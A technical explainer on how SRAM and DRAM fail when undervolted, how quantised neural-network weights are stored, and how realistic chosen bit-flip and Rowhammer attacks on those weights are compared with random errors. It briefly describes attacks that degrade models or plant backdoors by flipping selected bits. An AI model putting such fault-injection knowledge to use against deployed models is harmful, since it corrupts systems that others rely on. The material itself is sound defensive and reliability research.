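# Low-voltage memory faults and the realism of bit-flip attacks on quantised neural network weights

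## Memory cells, stored weights and the two kinds of bit error

A trained neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in computer memory as bits. If a bit changes while the network is in use, the computer uses a different weight from the one that training produced. The program keeps running because any pattern of eight bits is a valid 8-bit integer.

Reliability engineers and security researchers both study bit errors in memory. Reliability engineers are interested in saving energy. A memory chip draws less power at a lower supply voltage, but below some level a few of its cells start to fail, and no one chooses which ones. Security researchers study bit-flip attacks, in which someone damages or redirects a trained model by changing a few of its stored bits, selected for their effect. Both groups count flipped bits, but whether a finding from one field applies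 to the other depends on the hardware, and therefore on how memory stores a bit.

### SRAM and DRAM

Static random-access memory (SRAM) holds each bit in a feedback circuit. The usual cell has six transistors. Four of them form a pair of inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input, and each inverter's output feeds the other's input. When one side is high, it drives the other low, which keeps the first side high. The loop therefore has two stable states, one for 0 and one for 1, and keeps its state while it has power. The other two transistors connect the cell to the wires that read and write it.

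Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) stores a bit as electric charge on a capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. This cell is much smaller than a six-transistor cell, and so cheaper per bit, but its charge leaks away. The memory controller has to refresh every row of cells before too much charge is lost. *Understanding Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern DRAM Chips* (Chang, Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2017) describes memory in which each row is refreshed every 64 milliseconds. In GDDR6, the DRAM on many graphics cards, the interval is 32 milliseconds.

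To read any cell in a DRAM chip, the controller must first activate the cell's whole row, which lets the charge in all the row's cells flow onto wires leading to a line of sense amplifiers. The amplifiers detect the small voltage differences, latch the bits and push charge back into the cells. The controller closes the row before it opens another in the same bank, which is a block of rows that share one set of amplifiers. Chang and colleagues give 8 KB as the typical width of a row across a memory module, enough for about eight thousand 8-bit weights.

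Cost and density largely determine where each kind of memory is used. In a graphics processor (GPU), the on-chip caches are SRAM and the main memory beside the chip is DRAM. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, a 2026 design, has up to 288 GB of HBM4, which is stacked DRAM inside the processor's package. A large model's weights are stored in the DRAM and pass through the SRAM on their way to the arithmetic units. Some specialised accelerators keep weights in SRAM for longer. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) considers chips that use on-chip SRAM as a scratchpad for weights and intermediate results. The Groq 3 LPU, an accelerator that NVIDIA introduced in 2026, has 500 MB of SRAM per chip as its main working storage, and a rack combines 256 chips to hold larger models.

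Low voltage can cause errors in both SRAM and DRAM, but most attacks in the security literature rely on a fault that occurs only in DRAM and so cannot affect a weight that never leaves SRAM.

### Why anyone lowers the voltage

Whenever a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage. The power a chip spends on switching is its dynamic power, and the standard approximation is

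dynamic power ∝ voltage² × clock frequency.

A 10% cut in voltage at the same frequency thus saves 19% of the dynamic power (0.9² = 0.81). Cutting the frequency by 10% saves only 10% and slows the chip down. Idle transistors also leak power, which is not part of dynamic power, so the saving in total power is less than 19%.

Memory is a natural place to look for energy savings. Chang and colleagues cite measurements in which DRAM used 40% of the total energy in servers and 40% of the power in graphics cards, and Stutz and colleagues name data access and movement as a dominant part of an accelerator's energy use. There is also usually room to lower the supply voltage, because manufacturers set it high enough that even their worst chips work under the worst conditions they specify. Engineers call this safety margin the guardband.

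Undervolting means running a chip below its specified supply voltage. The minimum voltage, or Vmin, is the lowest voltage at which a given memory shows no bit errors. Down to Vmin, undervolting saves energy without reducing accuracy. Below Vmin, some bits are read incorrectly, starting with those in weak cells, which manufacturing variation has made likely to fail before their neighbours. The bit error rate, p, is the fraction of stored bits that are read incorrectly. At p = 1%, a memory holding a million 8-bit weights returns about 80,000 wrong bits.

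### How a quantised network stores its weights

Training normally works with floating-point numbers, which split a value into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. Many deployed networks store something simpler. Quantisation replaces each weight with a small integer, typically of 8 or 4 bits, and recovers an approximate real value by the rule that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out:

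value = scale × (stored integer − zero point).

The scale is a positive real number that sets the size of one step. The zero point is the integer that represents the value 0. With a scale of 0.005 and a zero point of 80, a stored 120 represents 0.005 × (120 − 80) = 0.2, and the integers from 0 to 255 cover the range from −0.4 to 0.875. Jacob and colleagues require zero to have an exact representation because networks often pad the edges of their arrays with zeros, and a small error in representing zero would enter every sum that includes the padding.

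Many formats use the symmetric version, which fixes the zero point at 0 and stores both negative and positive integers. The value is then the scale times the integer. One scale may apply to a whole tensor (an array of parameters) or to one channel of it. In the formats common for large language models, it may apply only to a short block of integers stored consecutively.

Quantisation is attractive partly because an 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one. This helps on a phone with little memory, and on a GPU that has to move the weights from DRAM repeatedly as it generates text. Integer arithmetic also needs simpler circuits and less energy than floating-point arithmetic.

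Quantised models usually keep some parameters at higher precision. Jacob and colleagues store biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, as 32-bit integers. Each bias is added to many outputs, so a rounding error in it would shift them all in the same direction, and there are so few biases that the extra bits take up almost no memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models also have such exceptions. The official Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 files in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, store the normalisation weights in floating point. These high-precision tensors hold a tiny share of a model's bits, and not all of those bits follow the simple integer rule above.

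### Error correction and Rowhammer

Many memories have some protection against wrong bits, most commonly SECDED (single error correction, double error detection). The memory stores a few check bits beside each word of data, and the controller tests the word against them on every read. If one bit is wrong, the controller identifies and repairs it. If two are wrong, it can detect the error but not correct it. SECDED is not designed for three or more wrong bits, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the controller may then flip a correct bit and pass on corrupted data without warning. Earlier analyses suggest that the workstation GPUs studied in the paper store 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data.

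Rowhammer is a DRAM fault in which repeatedly activating one row of cells flips bits in nearby rows. Each activation makes neighbouring cells lose a little charge, and a cell that loses enough before its next refresh reads back as the opposite value. Researchers call the activated row the aggressor and its neighbour the victim. *PVAC* (2026), which proposes a defence, defines the threshold as the number of times a row can open and close before any victim bit flips.

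Rowhammer became a security problem because the program that activates the aggressor row does not need permission to access the victim row. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), which summarises the 2014 paper that first described the fault in the academic literature, calls this a breach of memory protection because reading from one page of memory changes the data in another, which may belong to a different user of the same machine.

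### Two fault models

Stutz and colleagues formally define both kinds of error for the same quantised networks, so their paper is convenient for comparing the two.

In their model of random bit errors, every bit of every weight is wrong with the same probability p. To simulate one memory array, they draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each stored bit and flip the bit if its number is at most p. Because the numbers stay fixed, raising p adds new errors and keeps all the old ones. This imitates undervolting, where a cell that fails at one voltage will most likely fail at any lower one. They draw new numbers for each array. They know this is a simplification, since errors on some real chips cluster along columns, and flips from 0 to 1 need not be as common as flips from 1 to 0. They keep the uniform version because a model fitted to a few measured chips might not predict errors well on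 others.

Their other model has an adversary in it. The attacker knows the network, its weights and the quantisation scheme, and may flip up to a fixed number of bits, ε, anywhere in the weights. If v is the original string of stored bits and v′ the corrupted one, the constraint is

d(v, v′) ≤ ε,

where d counts the positions at which the two strings differ. Within that budget the attacker looks for the v′ that makes the network's error as large as possible. (Stutz and colleagues also allow at most one flip per weight, mainly because it simplifies the search.)

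The paper's attack budgets go up to only 320 chosen bit flips. In the earlier example's network of a million 8-bit weights, that is 0.004% of the bits, 250 times fewer than random errors at p = 1% would corrupt. But a test at a random error rate measures the average effect over all the places where errors could fall, whereas the attacker picks the most damaging set of places, so a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

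Random bit errors have an obvious physical counterpart in undervolted memory, but the link between chosen flips and real hardware is looser. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that not every selected bit will be vulnerable to a real Rowhammer attack, and they adopt a threat model "slightly stronger" than a realistic one because they want to test robustness. That is reasonable when designing a defence, but it is a weaker basis for estimating the danger to a deployed model. *ROBBIN* (2026), a paper on using Rowhammer to plant backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off), makes a similar criticism of earlier backdoor attacks of this type. It argues that they choose their bits at the level of the algorithm, and that none of them accounts for the full set of flips available on a particular device.

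### Five properties to compare

"Realistic" is too vague to settle this, because a fault can resemble the chosen-flip model in some respects but not others. It helps to consider five properties separately.

| Property | What it describes | Random bit errors | Chosen bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | How many stored bits go wrong | A fraction p of all bits | At most ε bits in total |
| Position | Which bits go wrong | Any bit, with equal probability | Whichever bits the attacker selects |
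| Direction | 0 to 1, or 1 to 0 | Both equally likely | Whichever the attacker needs |
| Repeatability | Whether the same cells fail again | Yes, within one memory array | Every selected bit flips without fail |
| Control | Who decides where the errors fall | Nobody | The attacker |

Comparing densities requires care with units, because undervolting studies report p, attack papers report a count of flips, and work on Rowhammer often reports flip density, the number of flippable cells per million bits of memory. A flippable cell is one that Rowhammer can flip on a particular device. An attack that needs 320 flips among 8 million bits needs 40 per million, but a memory with 40 flippable cells per million bits would be sufficient only if those cells stored exactly the bits the attack needs to flip.

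A memory fault occurs in a physical cell, and its effect depends on which bit of which weight that cell holds. In an unsigned 8-bit integer, the highest bit has 128 times the value of the lowest. The operating system decides which physical page of memory holds which part of the model, and this assignment can change from one run to the next.

A faulty cell in exactly the right position is still no use to an attacker if it can only flip in the wrong direction. If the cell can only go from 1 to 0 and the target bit is already 0, the fault cannot change it.

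If the same cells fail every time, an engineer can measure them once and train the network to tolerate their errors, although this has to be done again for each chip and voltage. An attacker also needs this repeatability to plan, because a flip found during preparation is of little use unless it happens again once the model's weights are in that memory.

Control describes how well an attacker can choose which bits flip. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of attacker who share a physical machine with the victim. A "surgical" attacker can cause a flip at an intended location in the victim's memory. A "blind" attacker can cause flips but cannot choose where they land and does not find out. The physical fault is the same in both cases. Knowing the model's weights helps the surgical attacker a great deal but hardly helps the blind one, who cannot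 act on the knowledge.

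## How SRAM cells fail at low voltage

Small, accidental variations in manufacturing largely determine in advance which cells will fail when an SRAM is undervolted, so nobody selects them. Following one cell through a read helps show how these variations cause failures, because reading a cell disturbs it more than leaving it alone does.

### A read that overwrites the bit

Suppose a cell holds a 0 on its left side and therefore a 1 on its right. Each of its two inverters has a pull-up transistor, which can connect the inverter's output to the supply, and a pull-down transistor, which can connect it to ground. In this state, the left pull-down transistor is on and keeps the left side at 0 volts.

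To read the cell, the memory charges the two bit lines, the wires on either side of it. It then turns on the two access transistors that join the cell to these wires. Current runs from the left bit line into the left side of the cell, and the pull-down transistor there has to drain it to ground. The voltage on the left bit line falls while the voltage on the right one stays high. A sense amplifier detects the difference, and the memory returns a 0.

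While the current flows, the left side sits slightly above 0 volts. This is harmless as long as the pull-down transistor is clearly stronger than the access transistor. But if the left side rises too far, the right inverter's output starts to fall, which makes the left inverter push the left side higher still. The loop then settles in the opposite state, and the read has overwritten the bit. A cell's noise margin is the amount of disturbance it can tolerate before this happens.

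Transistors made to the same design always differ slightly. *OpenYield* (2025), a set of benchmark circuits for SRAM designers, identifies random differences in the dopant atoms, the impurities that make silicon conduct, as a cause of mismatch between the transistors in a cell. *MATIC* (Kim, Howe and colleagues, 2017) explains that this mismatch gives the loop a fixed offset, whatever bit the cell holds, so the cell has a "preferred state" into which it falls more easily than into the other.

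At the rated voltage, the noise margin is much larger than the offset, and the cell reads correctly whichever value it stores. The margin shrinks as the supply voltage drops. At a voltage that varies from cell to cell, the pull-down transistor can no longer hold its node low against the current from the bit line, and a read flips the cell to its preferred state. Later reads return the same wrong value because the offset helps hold the cell in that state.

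Writing the correct bit again helps only until the next read. Raising the voltage does not recover the bit, because the cell keeps no trace of its old value. Kim, Howe and colleagues built a chip whose controller lowers the memory's voltage until one of a few test cells flips. The controller must then raise the voltage by a step and write the lost values back.

### Half of the weak cells do no harm

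A weak cell that prefers 1 corrupts a stored 0 and leaves a stored 1 alone. The bit error rate therefore depends on the data as well as on the memory. If f₁ is the fraction of cells that fail towards 1 at a given voltage, and f₀ the fraction that fail towards 0, then

p = f₁ × (share of stored bits that are 0) + f₀ × (share of stored bits that are 1).

When the data has as many 0s as 1s, p is half of f₁ + f₀, so about half of the weak cells cause errors. Network weights are often close to this balance because most layers have many small weights of both signs. In two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, a small positive weight starts with a run of 0s and a small negative weight with a run of 1s.

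At the bottom of the range, where every cell fails, the memory returns a fixed pattern of its cells' preferred states, whatever data was written to it. That pattern matches balanced data in about half of the positions, so p is about 50% even though every cell has failed.

Some published fault rates count failing cells and others count wrong bits, and the two can differ by a factor of two. Kim, Howe and colleagues report that 28% of the cells in their chip fail at 0.5 V. By the formula above, balanced data in that memory would have about 14% of its bits wrong.

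### Faults that a slower clock can cure

Besides destructive reads, *OpenYield* describes write failures, in which the circuit cannot force a new value into the cell, and hold failures, in which an idle cell loses its bit through leakage or a dip in the supply voltage. In an access-time failure, the cell works correctly, but the voltage difference between the two bit lines grows too slowly at low supply voltage and is still smaller than the sense amplifier's built-in error when the amplifier reads it.

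Allowing more time for a read fixes an access-time failure but doesn't prevent a destructive read. At the MATIC chip's full clock speed of 250 MHz, its designers couldn't lower the memory voltage below 0.65 V because of timing in the circuits around the cells. At 17.8 MHz they could lower it to 0.5 V, well into the range where reads overwrite cells.

*Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) describes the visible symptoms of an access-time problem in a production readout chip for a particle detector. Chips that failed one of the factory tests did so consistently at 1.20 V, with 2 to 26 wrong bits, and passed consistently at 1.50 V. The data packets always had the correct format, and only the contents that had passed through the memory block were wrong. Failures were more common towards the edge of the silicon wafer, which suggested that process variation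 was again why some chips failed and others from the same wafer did not.

### Where the errors begin

Engineers have measured when errors begin as the voltage drops in several quite different memories. Generations of chip manufacturing process are named by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a newer process.

The MATIC chip is a small neural network accelerator on a 65 nm process, with 9 KB of SRAM for its weights. Its designers wrote to every address, read it back twice, and recorded the position and direction of every wrong bit.

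*SAME-Infer* (Alam and Gupta, 2020) tested ten 45 nm microcontrollers, each with 176 KB of data memory and 64 KB of instruction memory, and lowered the voltage from 1 V to 0.6 V in 25 mV steps.

In *Fault Characterization Through FPGA Undervolting*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018) tested commercial FPGAs, chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Each chip contains hundreds or thousands of SRAM blocks of 16,384 bits each. On two 28 nm boards, the VC707 and the KC705, they lowered the supply voltage to the memory blocks alone in 10-millivolt steps, and at each step copied the blocks' entire contents to a computer 100 times.

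| Memory | Rated voltage | First errors | Further down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm accelerator (Kim, Howe and colleagues) | 0.9 V | 0.53 V | All reads fail near 0.4 V |
| 45 nm microcontrollers (Alam and Gupta) | 1 V | 0.80–0.85 V | Exponential growth below 0.75 V |
| 28 nm FPGA blocks (Salami and colleagues) | 1 V | Just below 0.61 V | About 0.06% of bits wrong at 0.54 V, then the chip stops |

The guardband is about 40% of the rated voltage in the first and third rows and 15–20% in the second. The rated voltage therefore does not reliably predict where errors start, and a figure in volts from one chip does not apply to another. Salami and colleagues note that their 0.61 V holds for ordinary laboratory conditions, and that a noisier environment could cause faults at higher voltages.

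For 14 nm chips the best-known curve comes from Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*. It averages over 32 SRAM arrays of 512 × 64 bits in an accelerator that Nandhini Chandramoorthy, one of the authors, had described with other engineers in 2019. They give voltages only as fractions of Vmin, which makes the curve easier to apply to other memories. At p = 1%, each access to the memory takes roughly 30% less energy than at Vmin. (The error rates in this curve are measurements, while the energy figures come from circuit simulation.)

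Stutz and colleagues cite a study of a large sample of 14 nm test chips. At clock speeds of up to 1 GHz, the chips' SRAM cells had a guardband of at least 15%. At 32.5% below the nominal voltage, more than 95% of the memory lines still had at most one failing cell, which SECDED can repair.

### Why the error rate climbs so fast

All of these groups describe the error rate as growing exponentially as the voltage falls below Vmin. In the 45 nm chips, lowering the voltage from 0.750 V to 0.725 V multiplied the error rate by 2.7. At that pace, it would grow tenfold with every 58 mV drop.

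The failure rate rises steeply as voltage drops because each cell has its own failure voltage, and these voltages roughly follow a bell curve. Just below Vmin, only the cells in the far tail fail. The curve rises quickly from the tail towards the middle, so a small further drop in voltage makes many more cells fail.

*A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024) measures how far a cell's supply can drop during a read before the cell loses its bit, for a memory of 16,384 cells. In a type of read that turns the access transistors on less strongly, this margin averaged 451.4 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 47.8 millivolts. A cell with no margin would lie 9.4 standard deviations below the average, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ under a normal distribution. With the cells' supply 10% lower, the probability rises to 2 × 10⁻¹².

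Both numbers are negligible in practice, but one is a billion times the other. They are also extrapolations, because nobody can observe events that rare in 16,384 cells, and the calculation depends on the real tail having the same shape as the ideal one.

The tail also explains why Vmin depends on memory size. At a voltage where one cell in a million fails, a 9 KB memory like MATIC's would have a 7% chance of containing a failing cell, while 500 MB of SRAM, the amount on the Groq 3 LPU, would contain about 4,000. The larger memory therefore has a higher Vmin even if its cells are just as good. Kim, Howe and colleagues make this point about their own chip and mention a 64-kilobit, 45 nm array in which failures began at about 0.66 V.

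### What newer work adds

The FPGA measurements stop at 0.54 V because the boards stop working below that voltage. *Shift-and-Safe* (Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero, 2024) extends the measured fault maps to lower voltages with a statistical model. In the model, the share of 16-bit words with at least one faulty cell rises from 1.1% at 0.54 V to 6.9% at 0.53 V, 23.8% at 0.52 V and 55.9% at 0.51 V. The first figure agrees with the hardware, where a fault rate of 0.07% per bit gives about 1.1% per 16-bit word, but the other three are extrapolations with no measurements to support them.

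Simulated error rates call for more caution than measured ones. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026) takes its error rates from a circuit simulation of a six-transistor cell with random device variations. The rate is about 0.25% at 1.0 V, 1.5% at 0.8 V and 3% at lower voltages. This curve is much flatter than any of the measured ones, and it includes errors at 1.0 V, where the FPGA blocks and the microcontrollers showed none. It may suit the simulated cell, but it poorly represents memory that a manufacturer would sell.

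Other recent papers rely on the older measurements. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) tests networks at error rates of up to 10%, and bases that ceiling on earlier studies of SRAM and DRAM. One of these found that p can exceed 10% in an SRAM at 76% of Vmin. In another, on a 28 nm SRAM, accepting p = 1% saved 71.6% of the dynamic power. *VolTune* (2026), a design for adjusting FPGA voltages while the chip is running, uses the experiments of Salami's group for how FPGA memory behaves when undervolted. The newest process in any of these low-voltage fault measurements is 14 nm, several generations behind the accelerators introduced in 2026. Newer SRAM should fail by the same mechanism, but may well do so at different voltages and rates.

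### Faults cluster

The FPGA faults were spread unevenly over the chip. At 0.54 V, Salami and colleagues found no faults in about 800 (38.9%) of the VC707's 2,060 blocks, while the worst block had about 465 faulty cells out of 16,384 (2.84%). If every cell were equally likely to fail, a block would have about ten faults on average. The chance of a block having none would be around one in 27,000, so probably no block would be fault-free.

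In *FPGAVolt*, a talk on the same project, Arslan (2020) groups the VC707's blocks by fault rate. The two groups with the highest fault rates contain 11% of the blocks and roughly 70% of all the faults, estimated from the groups' average rates.

Salami and colleagues compiled the same design several times, with the design software placing the parts of the circuit differently on the chip each time. Each physical block kept its fault rate across these layouts, so the cause lay in the silicon and not in the software's placement.

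Faults also follow patterns within each block, which has 1,024 rows of 16 cells. *MoRS* (Yüksel, Salami and colleagues, 2021) analysed the published fault maps cell by cell. Rows with faults typically had two, most often eight cells apart and never further. Down a column, the distance from one fault to the next was nearly always an even number of rows. Faults were more common in the first cells of a row.

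The positions of faults matter when the rows store weights. A row of 16 cells holds two 8-bit weights, so two faults eight cells apart hit the same bit position in both. The first cells are the most fault-prone, and Yüksel and colleagues found that a small digit-recognition network lost more accuracy when each weight's most significant bit was stored there than when the bit order was reversed.

They also tested a random model that had the correct number of faults and faulty blocks but scattered the faults evenly within those blocks. For the 8-bit version of the network at 0.56 V, its accuracy prediction was off by 23 percentage points. A model that also reproduced the spacing of faults within rows and columns was never off by more than about 6 points in any test. This is the best evidence that the standard assumption of random bit errors can fail on real hardware, although it comes from one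 family of FPGAs and two small networks.

Of the 14 nm chips that Stutz and colleagues profiled, one had faults that looked random and independent, while another had faults that lined up along columns. Cells in a column share bit lines and a sense amplifier, so a defect in these shared circuits would produce such a pattern, but Stutz and colleagues do not trace the cause. The faults in Alam and Gupta's 45 nm maps are also visibly clustered.

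### Which way the bits flip, and how reliably

In the random error model described earlier, flips to 1 and flips to 0 are equally likely. Stutz and colleagues report the measured split for three profiled chips in an appendix. These are the rates at the operating point where each chip's error rate is closest to 1%.

| Chip | All errors | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866% | 0.38% | 0.49% | 0.393% |
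| 2 | 1.01% | 0.82% | 0.19% | 0.105% |
| 3 | 0.597% | 0.496% | 0.0995% | 0.206% |

On chip 1, flips in the two directions are about equally common. On chips 2 and 3, flips from 0 to 1 are four to five times as common as flips from 1 to 0. A memory full of 0s on chip 2 would have 0.82% of its bits wrong, and a memory full of 1s would have 0.19%. The total in the second column is the sum of the two directions, so it counts cells that fail for either value. Data with equal numbers of 0s and 1s would have an error rate of about 0.5% on chip 2, half the listed total. Flipping every stored bit with the listed total probability, whatever its value, therefore simulates about twice as many errors as such data would suffer.

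The published stability figures for the FPGAs have a similar gap. They come from a test with every bit set to 1, which cannot detect cells that corrupt only 0s.

The last column of the table covers errors that recur at every access. Under the mechanism described at the start of this section, nearly all errors should recur, and the FPGA results fit that well. Over 100 repeats at 0.54 V, the VC707 averaged 652 faults per megabit (minimum 630, maximum 669, standard deviation 7.3), and their positions hardly changed. These stable positions are evidence of fixed differences between cells, but they do not identify the mechanism, because Salami and colleagues attribute the faults to timing rather than to destructive reads.

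Stutz and colleagues write that most errors in the 14 nm data persist across accesses, but their table puts persistent errors at 45% of the total on chip 1, 10% on chip 2 and 35% on chip 3. Presumably many cells are so close to their failure voltage that electrical noise determines whether each read is correct. In their simulations, Stutz and colleagues assume that a faulty cell errs on every access, which they describe as the worst case.

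The groups agree much more closely on what happens when the voltage changes. A cell that fails at one voltage also fails at lower ones, so the faults at a higher voltage are a subset of those at a lower one. Arslan calls this the fault inclusion property and reports it for the FPGAs. Stutz and colleagues show it in the 14 nm arrays. Alam and Gupta applied it by arranging programs in memory around the faults that appear at 0.65 V and running them on three chips at 0.70 V. The programs lost no accuracy compared with an arrangement made specifically for 0.70 V.

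### Temperature and age

A fault map is also specific to the temperature at which it was measured. When Salami and colleagues heated the VC707 from 50 °C to 80 °C, the fault rate dropped to less than a third. Heat usually slows a chip down, but at very low voltage it speeds the chip up, because the supply is barely above the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on. Heating lowers that threshold, so the transistors switch faster and fewer signals arrive late. The size of the effect differs between designs. At 50 °C the VC707's fault rate was 156% higher than the KC705's, and at 80 °C it was about 12% lower.

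Kim, Howe and colleagues observed the same tendency in the MATIC chip between −15 °C and 90 °C. They used eight of the weakest cells in each weight memory as test cells. These flip first, so the controller can detect their errors before other cells fail. The controller settled on lower voltages as the chamber warmed and higher ones as it cooled. An undervolted chip is thus most at risk of errors when it is cold, and a fault map made in a warm laboratory will miss some of the faults that appear outdoors in winter.

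Much less is known about the effect of age. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of ways to make circuits last, explains that the built-in error of sense amplifiers grows as their transistors degrade, which makes failed reads more likely. As more cells age, error correction also needs more check bits. Alam and Gupta expect the cells that fail first at low voltage to also fail first with age. If they are right, a low-voltage map would also predict which cells will fail first as a chip ages. This is plausible, but they did not age any chips to test it. The 100 FPGA repeats were only about a second apart, plus the time needed to copy the data, so they cannot show whether a map is still accurate after a year. Toca-Díaz and colleagues leave ageing out of their model.

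### From one chip to the next

The FPGA project included two KC705 boards of the same model. At the lowest voltage, one board's fault rate was more than four times the other's, and Arslan describes their fault maps as entirely different. Stutz and colleagues report that separate arrays on a single chip don't share a fault pattern either. The positions of a chip's weak cells are therefore random for practical purposes until someone tests that chip, although one can guess that they will cluster.

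At a fixed voltage and temperature, mostly the same cells fail each time in a given chip, with the main exception being cells close to their failure voltage. Engineers can therefore train a network around one chip's measured faults. Before the network is loaded onto the MATIC chip, a computer connected to the board steps through the voltages once and records the address, bit position and direction of every failure.

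## How DRAM fails at low voltage

A DRAM cell holds less charge at a lower voltage, but the undervolted cells that Chang and colleagues tested still kept their data for longer than the standard refresh interval. The team filled memory modules with 1s, switched refresh off and read the data back after delays of up to about two seconds. No cell lost its bit within 256 milliseconds, four times the standard interval, even at 1.15 V instead of the rated 1.35 V. After 2,048 milliseconds at 20 °C, an average module had lost 66 of its 17 billion bits at 1.35 V and 75 at 1.15 V. At 70 °C, the losses were 2,510 and 2,641 bits.

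The stored charge therefore survives undervolting quite well. Errors arise when the controller accesses it.

### Three steps with fixed deadlines

Each access has three timed steps. Activation connects a row of cells to their bitlines, the wires that columns of cells share. The bitlines rest at half the array's voltage between accesses. During activation, sense amplifiers drive each one to full voltage or to zero, depending on the stored bit. Restoration recharges the cells that activation has drained. Precharge closes the row and returns the bitlines to half voltage.

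The chip does not signal when a step is complete, so the controller waits for the times in the memory's specification. For the DDR3L (low-voltage) modules that Chang and colleagues tested, these times are 13.75 nanoseconds from activation to the first read, 35 nanoseconds from activation to precharge, and 13.75 nanoseconds from precharge to the next activation.

All three steps take longer at a lower voltage. In the paper's circuit model, a cell has a capacitance of 24 femtofarads and a bitline 144. When the two share their charge, a full cell moves its bitline by

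(V / 2) × 24 / (24 + 144) = V / 14,

where V is the array voltage. That is 96 millivolts at 1.35 V and 79 millivolts at 1.10 V, so the amplifier starts from a smaller signal, and it has a lower supply voltage to work with. The simulations treat a row as readable once the bitline reaches 75% of the array voltage, which takes longer the lower that voltage is. A controller that keeps to the old schedule may read a bitline too early, or close a row before its cells are full. It may also open the next row while the bitlines still lean towards the previous row's data.

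Late completion is the main cause of errors in DRAM, so extra time should help, although it does not prevent destructive reads in SRAM. A slower clock is not enough, because the array's steps run independently of the clock and controllers normally adjust the number of cycles to keep the wait constant. For example, the activation wait is 7 cycles at 1,066 million transfers per second and 14 cycles at 2,133 million, which is 13 nanoseconds in both cases.

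### What extra time repairs

Chang and colleagues checked this explanation by lengthening the activation and precharge waits in steps of 2.5 nanoseconds, up to 20 nanoseconds. With longer waits, many modules that had returned errors at a given voltage no longer did. Chang (2017), in *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems*, also reports that the memory can be read reliably in less time when the array voltage is higher.

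Below a certain voltage, extra waiting time no longer prevents errors. None of one vendor's modules worked reliably below 1.1 V at any latency setting up to 20 nanoseconds, and in a small subset of modules, errors remained even with waits of more than 50 nanoseconds. In the simulations, the array still worked at these voltages if it had enough time. Chang and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors arise in the channel, the wires that carry data between the module and the controller. Their test board lowered the voltage of the whole module, including the circuits that drive those wires. If they are right, some low-voltage DRAM errors do not originate in the cells, and a map of weak cells would not predict them.

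*Voltron* (Chang, Yağlıkçı et al., 2018) summarises a design that avoids this problem and causes no bit errors. It lowers only the array's voltage and gives the array's operations more time. In simulations of memory-intensive programs, the design cut the whole system's energy use by a modest 7.3% on average and slowed the programs by 1.8%.

### 124 chips from three vendors

Chang and colleagues tested 31 modules made between 2014 and 2016, each with four chips and a capacity of 2 GB. The modules came from three vendors that together held more than 90% of the DRAM market. At each voltage, the team wrote and read every row 30 times, usually at 20 °C, to find each module's Vmin.

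| Vendor | Modules | Vmin (number of modules) | Margin below 1.35 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.100 V (2), 1.125 V (8) | 17–19% |
| B | 12 | 1.100 V (6), 1.125 V (5), 1.150 V (1) | 15–19% |
| C | 9 | 1.150 V (2), 1.250 V (2), 1.300 V (5) | 4–15% |

Vendors A and B left wide voltage margins. Most of vendor C's modules had much smaller margins, and these spanned a wider range than the margins of all the modules from A and B.

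Chang and colleagues measured these voltages without the usual safety margin in the timing. They set the activation and precharge waits to 10 nanoseconds, the shortest that worked at the rated voltage, instead of the specified 13.75. At 1.25 V, 60% of vendor C's modules needed a precharge wait of 12.5 nanoseconds. An ordinary controller waits longer than that, so it would probably have read many of them correctly. A computer with standard timings should therefore reach lower voltages than those in the table before errors appear.

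In vendor A's modules, the fraction of 64-byte blocks with at least one wrong bit rose almost exponentially as voltage fell below Vmin. This fraction differs from the bit error rate p because a block with one wrong bit counts the same as a block with a hundred.

One step below Vmin, the errors were concentrated in parts of the module. In a typical module from vendor B, they fell in certain rows, at similar positions across several banks. In one from vendor C, only some banks had errors. Chang and colleagues offer two possible causes, manufacturing variation and the way power reaches different parts of the chip, but could not check either because the circuit designs are proprietary. As they lowered the voltage further, the errors spread across the entire module.

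Heat also affects DRAM differently from the undervolted FPGA memory described earlier, where heating reduced the number of faults. Chang and colleagues heated 13 DRAM modules to 70 °C, and the memory either became slower or showed no measurable change. Vendor A's modules showed no change, though the test could have missed effects smaller than 2.5 nanoseconds. Vendor B's needed more time mainly at 1.15 V and below. Vendor C's needed a longer precharge wait even at the rated voltage, up from 10 to 12.5 nanoseconds. A DRAM fault map made in a cool laboratory may therefore miss errors that appear in a hot server.

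### EDEN's four error models

Testing a network on real undervolted DRAM is slow, so researchers usually simulate the errors. *EDEN* (Koppula, Orosa et al., 2019), a framework for running neural networks on unreliable DRAM, derives four statistical models of these errors from tests of eight real modules. Each model has one parameter for how many cells are weak and at least one for how often a weak cell returns a wrong bit.

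| Model | Where errors fall | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evenly across a bank | Share of weak cells, P; chance that a weak cell errs, F |
| 1 | More on some bitlines (columns) | A separate P and F for each bitline |
| 2 | More on some wordlines (rows) | A separate P and F for each wordline |
| 3 | Evenly, but depending on the stored bit | One P; one F for cells storing 1 and another for cells storing 0 |

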